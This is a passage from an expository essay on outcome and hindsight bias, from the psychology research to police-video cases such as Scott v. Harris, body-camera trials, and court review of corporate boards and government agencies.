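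Replications of the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. One, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending and found a *d* of 0.60. The entry records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, cites findings of hindsight bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and the courts.

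### When the result is evidence

The obvious objection to this research is that a result can be evidence about the decision, as it was for the trustee who had only the ledger line. Baron and Hershey accepted this from the start. They distinguished what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both knew. If the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks, the result can be a clue to it. They remarked that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. They also thought it reasonable for someone who knew only that a space shuttle had had an accident to suspect a badly made decision.

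People can also use a result to learn about the odds they will face next time. Someone drawing from a deck without knowing which cards it contains learns about the deck from each draw. That helps with later choices, but it does not change how good the earlier choice was.

Suppose that 80 per cent of an organisation's decisions are good, and that harm follows 10 per cent of the good decisions and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 800 are good and 80 of those lead to harm. The other 200 are bad and 60 of those lead to harm. If a reviewer knows only that harm followed, the chance that the decision was good is

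0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.08 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 57 per cent.

The harm should make her much less confident, but the decision is still more likely to have been good than bad. If no harm had followed, the probability that it was good would have risen only from 80 to about 84 per cent. A second harm from the same person would lower it to about 31 per cent, assuming that his decisions are either all good or all bad and that the two harms are otherwise unconnected.

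This calculation also bears on a dispute among psychologists. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by results is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, summarises their criticism as saying that research had failed to establish that such judgements were a bias. He replied that the criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy that because bad decisions cause harm, a harm must have come from a bad decision. The inference is a fallacy if the reviewer concludes that the decision *was* bad, but it is sound if she only lowers her estimate from 80 to 57 per cent. We can't tell whether real reviewers move too far without knowing how much the result should have moved them, and outside the laboratory we rarely know that.

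The more the reviewer learns about the decision itself, the less the result should move her. The table keeps the same rates of harm and changes only how confident she is after reading the file:

| Confidence that the decision was good, from the file alone | After harm | After no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 84% |
| 90% | 75% | 92% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the file contains everything that bears on the quality of the decision: what the person knew, what they could have found out, which options they had and how they chose. The reviewer can judge the decision from the file alone, and the harm adds no information about its quality. If she still marks the decision down because of the harm, she is making the error that Baron and Hershey tried to isolate.

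Few files are that complete, so the reviewer often has to rely on the result or find out more. But reviewing only the decisions that ended badly would be a mistake. In the example, 140 of the 200 bad decisions did no harm, so an organisation that investigated only harms would miss 70 per cent of its bad decisions. Of the 140 decisions it did examine, 80 would be good.

### What reduces the error

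Telling people to ignore the result seems to do little. Fischhoff's students could not ignore it when asked, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand "might help". For outcome bias, Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people relied less on results if the researchers drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating.

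Hiding the result is more direct, since reviewers cannot react to what they do not know. Aiyer and colleagues describe a parallel from science, in which journal reviewers in an experiment received one of two versions of a manuscript. The versions were identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other did not. A larger proportion of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version. Some journals now use Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods before the results exist.

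An organisation that hides results from its reviewers needs to include cases that ended well, because reviewers who see only cases that ended in harm will guess the result. Someone who doesn't know the result should also choose the documents. When the file contains little information, hiding the result removes a real clue. To address this, the reviewer can rate the decision first, then see the result and say whether it gives her a reason to look for missing information. The 1988 surgery experiment and its replication give no reason to expect blind ratings to be kinder on average. Neither included people who saw no result, so they cannot show whether failures lower ratings more than successes raise them.

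Organisations can also hold a decision-maker accountable for how she decided (process accountability) instead of how things turned out (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people made better judgements when they expected to explain their procedure, but not when they expected to answer only for accuracy. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider literature in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about process and whose views they do not know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them.

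Later work by Philip Tetlock's group complicates the case for judging decisions by process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew with time. Process accountability was better at getting people to share useful knowledge. The accuracy finding does not contradict the argument about single decisions, because luck averages out over many forecasts.

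Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* that process accountability made people more likely to follow recommended practice, while outcome accountability made them more likely to depart from it. Whether following the practice helps or hurts depends on how well it suits the situation.

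## Police video: a clear record and a disputed judgement

Most reviewers in those experiments worked from a short written account. A video gives far more detail, and in 2007 the US Supreme Court treated one as settling a case about police use of force.

### A car chase in Georgia

In March 2001 a county deputy in Georgia clocked Victor Harris, aged 19, driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. The deputy switched on his blue lights, and Harris sped away down a mostly two-lane road, at times faster than 85. Timothy Scott, another deputy, heard the radio call and joined the pursuit without knowing why it had started. After six minutes and nearly ten miles, he asked his supervisor for permission to spin Harris's car to a stop, a standard police manoeuvre, and the supervisor told him to "take him out". Scott decided the cars were going too fast for the manoeuvre and instead rammed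 the back of Harris's car. The car ran down an embankment and overturned, leaving Harris paralysed from the neck down.

Harris sued Scott for using excessive force, which is an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. Scott asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. A court may grant it only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and the court must normally assume the other side's version of the facts is true. Two lower courts denied Scott's request and said a jury should hear the case.

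But cameras in the police cars had filmed the chase. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the video contradicted Harris's account so plainly that no reasonable jury could believe him. Nobody claimed that the tape was doctored or that events had differed from what it showed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the majority was happy to let the tape "speak for itself", and the Court put a copy on its website.

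Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, watched the same tape and disagreed with Scalia that Harris had forced drivers in both directions onto the shoulder. Stevens thought they had already pulled over because they heard the sirens. He also saw Harris keep control of the car, signal most times he overtook, and slow down once to let oncoming traffic pass. The tape showed cars at the side of the road, but not why their drivers had stopped there.

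The video also could not show what would have happened if the police had given up the chase. Stevens thought they could have arrested Harris later, since they had his number plate. Scalia answered that Harris might not have believed the chase was over and might have kept driving recklessly. He added that if the police had to let reckless drivers go, every fleeing motorist would have a reason to drive recklessly.

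The justices also had to weigh the risks. Scalia accepted that ramming was perhaps more likely to kill Harris than the chase was to kill a bystander, but he gave the bystanders more weight because Harris had chosen to flee. Suppose ramming had a 1 in 2 chance of killing Harris and removed a 1 in 20 chance that he would kill one bystander. A judge who counts the two lives equally should reject the ramming, but one who counts the bystander's life more than ten times as heavily should accept it. The two judges could agree about everything on the tape and about both probabilities, and still disagree about whether the ramming was justified.

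Scott had permission for one manoeuvre but used another, and the majority said in a footnote that it was irrelevant whether he had permission for the one he used.

### What 1,350 viewers made of the tape

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, tested the majority's claim by showing the video to about 1,350 American adults drawn at random from an online panel of some 40,000. Participants first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including how fast Harris drove and that Scott deliberately rammed his car, knowing this could kill him. They then watched about six minutes of footage and rated their agreement with statements about the chase.

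About 75 per cent agreed that the danger Harris posed justified Scott's decision, though nearly a quarter of all participants agreed or disagreed only slightly. Seventy-four per cent thought Harris was more at fault than the police. Participants were more divided about whether the police should have chased him at all, with about 45 per cent saying the chase had not been worth the danger to the public.

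The table gives average answers for some of the groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The labels "egalitarian" and "hierarchical" are based on participants' answers to earlier questions about how far society should rank people by things like sex, race and class.

| Group | Harris put the public at great risk of death | The chase was not worth the danger | The danger justified Scott's decision |
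|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.42 | 3.87 | 3.51 |
| White | 5.03 | 3.04 | 4.55 |
| Democrats | 4.85 | 3.55 | 4.07 |
| Republicans | 5.14 | 2.70 | 4.82 |
| Egalitarian | 4.90 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Hierarchical | 5.05 | 2.84 | 4.73 |

Every group tended to agree that Harris's driving was deadly, but they disagreed more about how the police should have responded. Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.29 points on the risk to the public and by 0.75 points on whether that risk justified the ramming.

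Kahan and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict the answers of people who combine several of these characteristics. One of their imaginary jurors, Linda, is a Black liberal from Pennsylvania with egalitarian views and a modest income. The model predicts that 67 per cent of people like her would agree that Harris was a lethal danger to the public, and that 65 per cent would deny that the danger justified Scott's decision, so at least 32 per cent would accept the danger and still reject the force. Among people like Ron, a rich and very conservative white man from Arizona, over 80 per cent would side with Scott.

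So viewers who agreed about what had happened, and even about how dangerous it was, could still disagree about whether Scott was right. People's backgrounds explained only a small part of this disagreement. Race, politics, income and the other characteristics together accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in views on the ramming. Black participants made up 6 per cent of the sample, or about 80 people, so their averages are less certain than the others. Participants also knew that Harris had been left paralysed, which may have affected everyone's ratings, and they did not hear lawyers or discuss the case as jurors would.

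Kahan and his co-authors favour the explanation that people tend to perceive facts in ways that suit the values of their groups. Some participants may instead have seen the same facts as others but cared more about Harris's life, or known more people whom the police had treated badly. The survey can't easily separate these explanations, because responses to a statement such as "the chase was not worth the danger" depend on both factual and value judgements.

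Defenders of the Court can point to the 75 per cent. Kahan and his co-authors reply that the Court's majority sided with Scott and also declared that no reasonable person could disagree, which dismissed the views of a recognisable minority of citizens. They would have objected less if the Court had reached the same result on another ground, such as the need for consistent verdicts in police-chase cases. Wasserman (2008), in *Video Evidence and Summary Judgment*, attributes the mistake to a "myth" that video is objective and needs no interpretation.

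Scalia wrote that once the facts are settled, whether the force was reasonable is "a pure question of law", which judges decide. On that view, it doesn't matter how many jurors would have found the ramming unjustified. Stevens thought the question belonged to a jury. The justices therefore also disagreed about who should make the judgement, and a clearer video could not have settled that.

### Judging force from the officer's position

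The majority took its standard from the Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*. According to the opinion, Graham, a diabetic, needed orange juice to stop an insulin reaction. He hurried into a shop, saw the queue and hurried out again. Connor, a police officer, saw this, became suspicious and followed the car as a friend drove Graham away. Graham's diabetes was an innocent explanation for his behaviour, but Connor did not know he was diabetic.

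The Court held that judges must ask how the situation would have looked to a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or running away, according to the opinion as quoted in Police Magazine. According to a training text from FLETC, the US government's training centres for law enforcement, the actual officer's beliefs are irrelevant, whether good or bad. Connor may honestly have thought that Graham was a shoplifter, but the test is whether a reasonable officer could have thought so.

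This standard differs from all three views that criminal lawyers have taken of Dadson, the constable who shot a wood thief. It excludes facts the officer could not have known, so the thief's unknown convictions would not have helped Dadson. It also ignores the officer's motive. If the old rule about shooting felons still applied, a constable who knew of the convictions and fired out of a grudge would meet the standard, although Gardner would say he was not justified.

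To apply the test, a court needs to know what information the officer had, and a camera records only part of that. Scott knew that other officers had blocked some of the roads leading onto the highway, but not whether they had blocked all of them. The footage doesn't show what he knew about the roadblocks, which affects how much traffic a reasonable officer in his place would have expected. The footage also differs from what Scott could see from his seat and what he noticed at that speed. A reviewer who pauses and replays the tape can easily spot things that an officer would have missed.

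Footage can also mislead in simpler ways. Stevens noted that the sirens sound faint on the recording, possibly because of soundproofing in the police car, and he thought his colleagues had underrated them as a warning to other drivers. He also suspected that the majority had been frightened by a few images that looked like explosions but were only the headlights of passing cars. The tapes in evidence were in colour, but the copy that the Court put online was in black and white. According to Kahan and his co-authors, this hid the colour of the traffic lights and turned street signs and headlights into indistinct flashes. Members of the public who accepted the invitation to judge for themselves therefore saw a poorer recording than the justices had.

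### How much of the encounter counts

Even with a good recording, a court has to decide how much of the encounter to consider. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. A dashboard camera recorded the stop. In a conversation of less than two minutes, Felix said that he smelled marijuana and told Barnes several times to stop "digging around" in some papers. When Felix ordered him out of the car, Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. He couldn't see inside because his head was above the roof. Two seconds after jumping on, he began to fire. Barnes managed to stop the car before he died.

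Barnes's mother sued. The lower courts applied a rule that limited them to the moment of the threat, here the two seconds before the first shot. They found that an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and ruled for Felix. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court must consider all the relevant circumstances "as then known to the officer", and that this inquiry "has no time limit". The moment of the shooting will often matter most, but earlier events can show why a reasonable officer would have read a movement as threatening or harmless.

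Judge Patrick Higginbotham of the appeals court wrote the opinion that found for Felix under the two-second rule. In a separate opinion in the same case, he said he would have found the shooting unreasonable if the law had let him consider the whole encounter. His conclusion therefore depended on how many of the same facts he was allowed to use.

A longer view can also favour the officer. Kagan cited the earlier case *Plumhoff v. Rickard*, in which police shot a driver whose car had almost come to a standstill. The shooting was justified partly because he had fled for the previous five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away. The longer view also helped the deputy in *Scott v. Harris*. The majority conceded that Harris was not threatening any other car or pedestrian when the deputy rammed him, so a judge who watched only those seconds would have seen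 a deputy run a speeding driver off a clear road.

The Court did not decide whether it counts against an officer that he helped create the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the doorsill. It sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider. The video shows him jump, but the judges still need a rule for deciding how the jump affects whether the shots that followed were justified.

### Whether cameras change what officers do

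Many supporters of police cameras hoped the cameras would prevent disputed encounters as well as document them, since officers and the public may both behave better when they know a camera is running. Campaigners including the American Civil Liberties Union urged police forces to adopt body-worn cameras, and by 2015 almost all large American police departments had adopted them or planned to.

The largest trial at the time took place in Washington, DC. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) describe how the city's police department randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers and gave none to the other 1,035. The researchers published their analysis plan before they obtained the results. They then used official records to compare the two groups over about seven months on use of force, complaints from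 the public, arrests and other police activity, and how prosecutors and courts handled the charges.

The officers mostly did as the trial required. Those with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for those without. The main results below cover the 1,922 officers who worked in the city's seven police districts. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors.

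| Outcome, per 1,000 officers per year | Estimated effect of cameras | Standard error | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | 87 | −97 to +245 |
| Complaints | +57 | 41 | −23 to +137 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | 277 | −671 to +415 |

None of the effects the researchers measured, including these, is statistically distinguishable from zero, and they describe the effects as very small. The ranges are consistent with some effect in either direction, so the trial is better evidence against a large fall in the use of force than against a small one.

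Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons why they might have missed a real effect. Washington may be unusual, but they found no significant effect in any of the seven districts, which differed considerably from one another. Officers without cameras may have behaved better because they often worked beside colleagues who had them; about a third of calls involved officers from both groups. Yet use of force and complaints against officers did not change in either group after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and security cameras might already have been influencing officers' behaviour, so the researchers also looked at force used at night, when fewer people are filming, and again found no effect.

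A harder problem is that the figures for force came from the officers' own reports. If the cameras led officers to report incidents they would previously have left unreported, the use of force could have fallen without the figures showing it. The researchers thought it implausible that cameras greatly affected unreported force while barely affecting reported force, but they had no data to check this.

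Earlier trials had given mixed results. The best known, in Rialto, California, in 2012, suggested that cameras calmed encounters, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*. Trials in Britain and the United States then found that force rose at some sites and fell at others, and that complaints fell at some but not all. Many of these trials were small, or assigned cameras to shifts rather than to officers. When cameras are assigned by shift, the same officer works both with and without one, and habits from the camera days may carry over to the others. This would make a real effect harder to find, so it cannot explain why some trials found one. Small samples can explain those findings, because chance alone will produce large differences in both directions. Together, the trials do not support a general claim that recording makes officers use less force.

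Some of the variation may come from who decides when the camera runs. In 2016 the criminologist Barak Ariel and colleagues compared ten randomised trials by how closely officers had followed the recording rules, and attributed increases in force to officers' discretion over their cameras. That comparison is weaker evidence than the trials themselves, because nobody assigned discretion at random. If officers switch their cameras on only when an encounter turns violent, recording will be associated with more violence even if it did not cause it.

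In Washington, officers had to start recording as soon as they received a call or began any action on their own initiative. The department averaged at least one video per call on 98 per cent of days in 2016. The trial tested cameras under a strict rule that officers mostly seem to have followed, so it can't show what happens where officers have more choice about when to record.

The choice also affects how useful the footage is. The camera that filmed the start of Harris's flight came on automatically when the deputy switched on his blue lights, so the tape leaves out the speeding that prompted the stop. Both sides agreed about the speeding, so the gap mattered little. But if Felix had worn a camera and switched it on only as he jumped onto the doorsill, it would have recorded roughly the two seconds the lower courts considered and none of the earlier events the Supreme Court told them to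 consider.

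## Boards and agencies in court: judging how a decision was made

When a court reviews a police shooting, it asks whether the force was reasonable. When shareholders sue directors over a decision that lost money, judges in Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are registered, usually examine how the directors made the decision rather than whether it was reasonable.

Courts review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), which Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints, the Delaware Supreme Court describes the rule as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company's best interests. A court will look further only if a shareholder rebuts that presumption. She can do so by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the deal, acted in bad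 faith, or did not inform themselves. Directors have to learn "all material information reasonably available to them" before they decide, but they breach this duty only through gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

Delaware judges look closely at whether directors gathered the information they needed, but mostly decline to ask whether the directors' conclusion was sensible. Courts in other states are similarly reluctant. A New York court cleared the board of American Express even though it had given up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money and got nothing convincing in return.

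### A company sold in two hours

The directors lost in Van Gorkom. Trans Union made most of its money by leasing railway cars, and it had more tax credits than it could use. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was nearing the compulsory retirement age of 65. In September 1980 he asked the company's controller whether a buyer who paid $55 a share, or $690 million in all, could borrow most of the money and repay it within five years out of Trans Union's cash flow. The calculation would show whether a buyer could finance that price, but not what the company was worth. Van Gorkom then proposed the price himself to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to pay it if the board accepted by the evening of Sunday 21 September.

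Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on a Saturday and told hardly anyone what it was for. He spoke for twenty minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study, and he had not read it either. He did not tell them that he had suggested the price or how he had arrived at it. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, said that $55 was in the fair range but "at the beginning of the range", and no director asked him why. A lawyer told them they might be sued if they turned the offer down. After about two hours they approved the sale. That evening, before any director had read the agreement, Van Gorkom signed it at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

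The $55 offer was about 48 per cent above Friday's closing price of $37.25, but the Delaware Supreme Court held, by three to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. The court did not find that $55 was too low, and the shareholders who sued had not claimed that the price was grossly inadequate. It sent the case back for a judge to decide what the shares had been worth on the day of the meeting. The directors would owe damages only if the shares had been worth more than $55.

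The majority objected that the directors had no way of telling whether the price was fair. The directors compared it with the market price, although they believed that the market undervalued the company. If the shares were worth $65, an offer could be 48 per cent above the market price and still be 15 per cent too low. The majority said that the law did not require an outside valuation or a banker's opinion, and that directors may rely on reports from their own officers. But a report has to bear on the decision, and the directors may not rely on it blindly. If anyone had questioned Romans, he would presumably have explained that his figures were rough and that he had never tried to value the company.

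Justice McNeilly, who dissented, accepted the majority's statement of the rule but disagreed about how it applied. He thought these directors could judge an offer on the spot. The five who worked for Trans Union had spent a combined 116 years there, and the five outsiders had a combined 78 years' experience as chief executives. In the two months before the meeting, the board had also discussed a new five-year forecast and a long study of the company by the Boston Consulting Group. The directors probably knew the business well enough to have a view of its prospects. But they could not have known from experience that the $55 came from a financing calculation, the fact most likely to have made them ask for more.

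The directors said they had approved the sale on the conditions that Trans Union could accept a better offer and could give other bidders its private information. Neither condition appears in the minutes, in any notes of the meeting or in the board's resolution. The directors never produced the agreement in its original form, and they did not call as a witness the lawyer who had advised them. The court inferred that the document and the lawyer would not have supported their account. The inference was fair because the directors controlled the missing evidence and had good reason to produce it if it helped them.

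### Information that came too late

The directors also argued that the court should consider what they learned and did over the following four months. The majority rejected this "post hoc approach". It judged the 20 September decision on the information reasonably available that day, and then asked separately whether the board had later corrected the mistake.

After senior managers threatened to resign, the board met on 8 October and approved changes meant to let Trans Union look for other buyers, again without seeing the text. The changes as Pritzker wrote them let Trans Union withdraw only if it completed another deal or signed a definitive agreement with someone else at a higher price. In December the investment firm Kohlberg, Kravis, Roberts offered the equivalent of $60 a share, subject to financing, and withdrew within hours. Van Gorkom did not mention the offer to the board that afternoon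 because he considered it dead. General Electric's credit company was prepared to bid $2 to $5 more than Pritzker but needed another 60 to 90 days, which Pritzker would not give it.

The full board did not review the whole history, including who had proposed the price and what Romans thought of it, until 26 January 1981. By then, if it had withdrawn without a better deal, Pritzker could have sued for breach of contract. If the board had reviewed the history in September, before Van Gorkom signed, it could have turned Pritzker down with little consequence.

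Holders of almost 70 per cent of the shares later voted for the merger. The majority of the court held that this vote did not excuse the board either, because the papers the board sent shareholders described the premium as "substantial" and left out that nobody had valued the company.

Insurance for directors became much more expensive after the ruling. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies use their charters to exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and such clauses are now standard. The casebook's editor calls Van Gorkom the one case in which Delaware courts made directors with no personal stake pay for such a breach, and doubts they would do so on the same facts today.

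### An expensive hire at Disney

The closest Delaware courts have come since was a trial about Michael Ovitz, one of the most powerful agents in Hollywood. Disney hired him as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after fourteen months with about $130 million in severance. Shareholders sued the directors, who won after a 37-day trial. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2006 (*In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*).

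The process had obvious faults. Irwin Russell, the director who negotiated Ovitz's pay, warned in a paper that the pay would "raise very strong criticism", but he showed the paper only to Ovitz and to Michael Eisner, Disney's chief executive. Disney announced the appointment on 14 August. The board's compensation committee did not meet to consider the terms until 26 September, when it spent an hour on them and other business. Its members had a summary of the terms but no draft of the contract. *The Disney Decision* (2005), the law firm Cadwalader's account of the trial judgment, reports that the board fell "significantly short" of best practice but kept the protection of the business judgment rule.

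Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* asks whether the judges had changed the law since *Van Gorkom* or only faced different facts. The facts could explain much of the difference. At Disney, Russell had worked through the figures with a pay consultant and with Raymond Watson, a fellow director who had helped design earlier packages. Both men sat on the committee. Trans Union's directors had no documents and relied on a chairman who had not read the agreement. The stakes also differed, since Disney was hiring one executive and Trans Union was selling itself. But the result also fits the casebook's suggestion that courts have become more lenient in practice, and two cases are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

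In the Disney case, Eisner said he had telephoned the other directors in August about the appointment. The shareholders objected that no document from the time showed what the calls were about. Eisner and six other directors testified that the conversations took place, and his telephone log supported them. The log could establish that he made the calls but not what he said, so the trial judge had to decide whether to believe the witnesses. The appeal judges left that decision to him.

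Disney's share price rose 4.4 per cent on the day it announced Ovitz's appointment, adding more than $1 billion to the company's market value. Anyone who judged the appointment by its results would have praised the board in August 1995 and condemned it in December 1996 for the same decision. The appeal court said the committee should have studied a spreadsheet, prepared with an expert, that showed what Ovitz would receive in each foreseeable circumstance, and attached it to the minutes. *Disney Affirmed*, by Potter Anderson, a firm that represented one of the defendants, recommends this guidance to boards that want to avoid long inquiries. The committee would have learned from the spreadsheet what dismissal might cost, and a court could later have seen from it that the committee knew.

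### Decisions that look stupid afterwards

William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, gave the fullest defence of this approach in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and settlements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders wanted the directors to repay the money. Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little because he thought their claims were extremely weak.

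In a passage that lawyers often cite, he says that a court can never decide whether directors took proper care by looking only at the content of a decision that led to a loss, without considering the process behind it. Even if a judge or jury later thinks the decision was wrong, "stupid", "egregious" or even "irrational", the directors are not liable if their process was rational or they used it in a good-faith effort to serve the company. Otherwise, he warns, "ill-equipped judges or juries" would second-guess them, and investors would be worse off in the long run.

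Allen also argues on moral grounds that shareholders who wanted better judgement than their directors could offer should have elected other directors. He quotes an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who asked, "Must a director guarantee that his judgment is good?" This is a fair answer to the complaint that an honest director was not clever enough. It is less convincing when the decision was irrational, because a very bad conclusion is some evidence that the directors weren't trying. Allen's rule lets a court use such a conclusion as evidence about the process, but not as a separate ground for liability.

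Caremark's directors were accused of failing to notice payments for referrals that they had not decided to make. Allen said that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings it timely and accurate information, including about whether the company is obeying the law, and that only a "sustained or systematic" failure to do so would make directors liable. Caremark easily passed this test. It had a guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers usually reviewed every year, an internal audit plan, and later an ethics manual with a confidential hotline. In 1993 its outside auditor found no material weakness in its controls.

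Every version of the guide prohibited payments for referrals. Over much of the same period, according to one indictment, Caremark and its predecessor paid a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to promote a growth hormone. Some payments were made as research grants and others under consulting agreements, although prosecutors said he did almost none of the consulting described in his 1991 contract. Someone who checked that contract against the guide could have found that it complied, and would have discovered the problem only by asking what work the doctor had done.

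### The reasons an agency gives

American courts treat public agencies more strictly. The leading case began when the managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred shares into shares in the new company but made the managers give theirs up for what they had paid plus interest. The Commission said that principles of fairness already established by judges required this.

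In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that those principles did not require this. The Commission might instead have justified its order by finding that such purchases threatened the interests Congress had told it to protect, but the Court called this possibility "immaterial" because the Commission had made no such finding. A court has to judge an agency's order on the grounds on which the agency acted, and the agency has to disclose those grounds clearly.

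Stack (2007) points out that this rule is unusual. The Supreme Court regularly upholds an Act of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court can uphold a lower court's judgment despite the wrong reasoning, but a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The rule resembles the decision against Dadson, the constable who could not rely on convictions he had not known about when he fired. But an agency usually gets another chance. The Commission reconsidered the managers' shares and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and on the statute. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), in an opinion by Justice Murphy.

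The managers therefore lost anyway, after four more years. Those years were not necessarily wasted, because in 1943 nobody entitled to decide whether the managers' purchases were harmful had done so. If the judges had accepted the better argument from the Commission's lawyers, they would have approved a judgement that the Commission had not made.

### The census question

An agency can also give a reason that would be good enough if it were true. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court decided two questions by five to four, with Chief Justice John Roberts in the majority on both.

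On the first issue, the majority held that the evidence before Ross could support his choice. The Census Bureau had warned that the question would discourage some households from replying, but Ross was entitled to weigh that risk against the value of the answers. On the second issue, a different majority sent the decision back because it did not believe his explanation. Documents showed that Ross had been pursuing the question since soon after he took office, and that the Department of Justice requested it only after his staff had looked for another department willing to do so. Roberts concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

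Judges who review an agency normally read only the administrative record, which the agency itself compiles. The first record in this case included a letter in which the Department of Justice asked for the question. The letter was authentic, and anyone could verify its date and author, but it gave a misleading picture of why Ross had acted. The fuller story emerged after the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages to the record and the trial judge let lawyers question officials.

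Roberts accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as its stated one, and that politics may influence it. But the only reason Ross gave did not seem to explain what he had done. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, said that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now look for hidden motives. Ross's department could in principle have tried again with its real reason, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had done, but the census forms had to go to the printer. The government dropped the question in July 2019.

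These cases leave company directors and public officials in different positions. Suppose a board and an agency each choose supplier A over supplier B and record that A is cheaper. Both have misread a complicated bid, and B is actually cheaper. A is much safer, but nobody considered that. If the board took reasonable care over the bids, the business judgment rule still protects it despite its honest mistake. The agency loses, and the court will not uphold its decision on the ground that A is safer. The board would also be at risk if it had invented its reason, because that would suggest bad faith.

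Part of the explanation is that shareholders choose their directors and can sell their shares if they dislike the results. People regulated by an agency have neither option, but they can at least insist that it give sound reasons for its decisions.

### Whether this rewards paperwork

Mitchell (2023), in *Proceduralism*, argues that Delaware's courts have gone badly wrong. For most of the twentieth century, she says, they deferred to directors' expertise. During the takeovers of the 1980s they seemed to become stricter. They required a board that fought off a hostile bidder to show that its response was reasonable, and they blocked a sale of the cosmetics company Revlon because its board had not tried to get shareholders a fair price. Over the following decades, in her account, the courts reduced these demands to set procedures. If directors with no stake in a deal approve it, or shareholders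 ratify it, judges presume that the price is fair without checking. Directors who follow the procedures are safe "whether such actions offered their shareholders a fair price or a price at all".

Trans Union is a good test of her complaint. If Van Gorkom had handed out the agreement on the Friday, commissioned a short valuation and held a second meeting, his directors would probably have won the case, and the shareholders might have received the same $55. But a valuation might have led the board to ask Pritzker for more or to give other bidders more time. The interest from Kohlberg, Kravis, Roberts and General Electric suggests that a higher price was possible. McNeilly could reply that Trans Union's bankers had approached buyers from a list of over 150 companies and that none made a lasting firm offer above $55.

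Defenders of process review argue first that judges know little about business. A judge can tell whether anyone read a contract, but she has no special ability to say what a railcar company is worth. The argument has limits, because Delaware's judges value companies when they have to. The majority in Van Gorkom ordered a valuation to calculate damages.

They also point to hindsight, since judges see these decisions only after something has gone wrong. But reviewing the process does not remove this problem, because the anaesthetists who rated the same care more harshly after a permanent injury were also judging process. A judge who knows that Ovitz cost Disney $130 million may be more inclined to think an hour's meeting was too short than if he had stayed and succeeded. A fixed list of steps leaves less room for hindsight than a general question about care, but it also makes Mitchell's scripts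 more likely.

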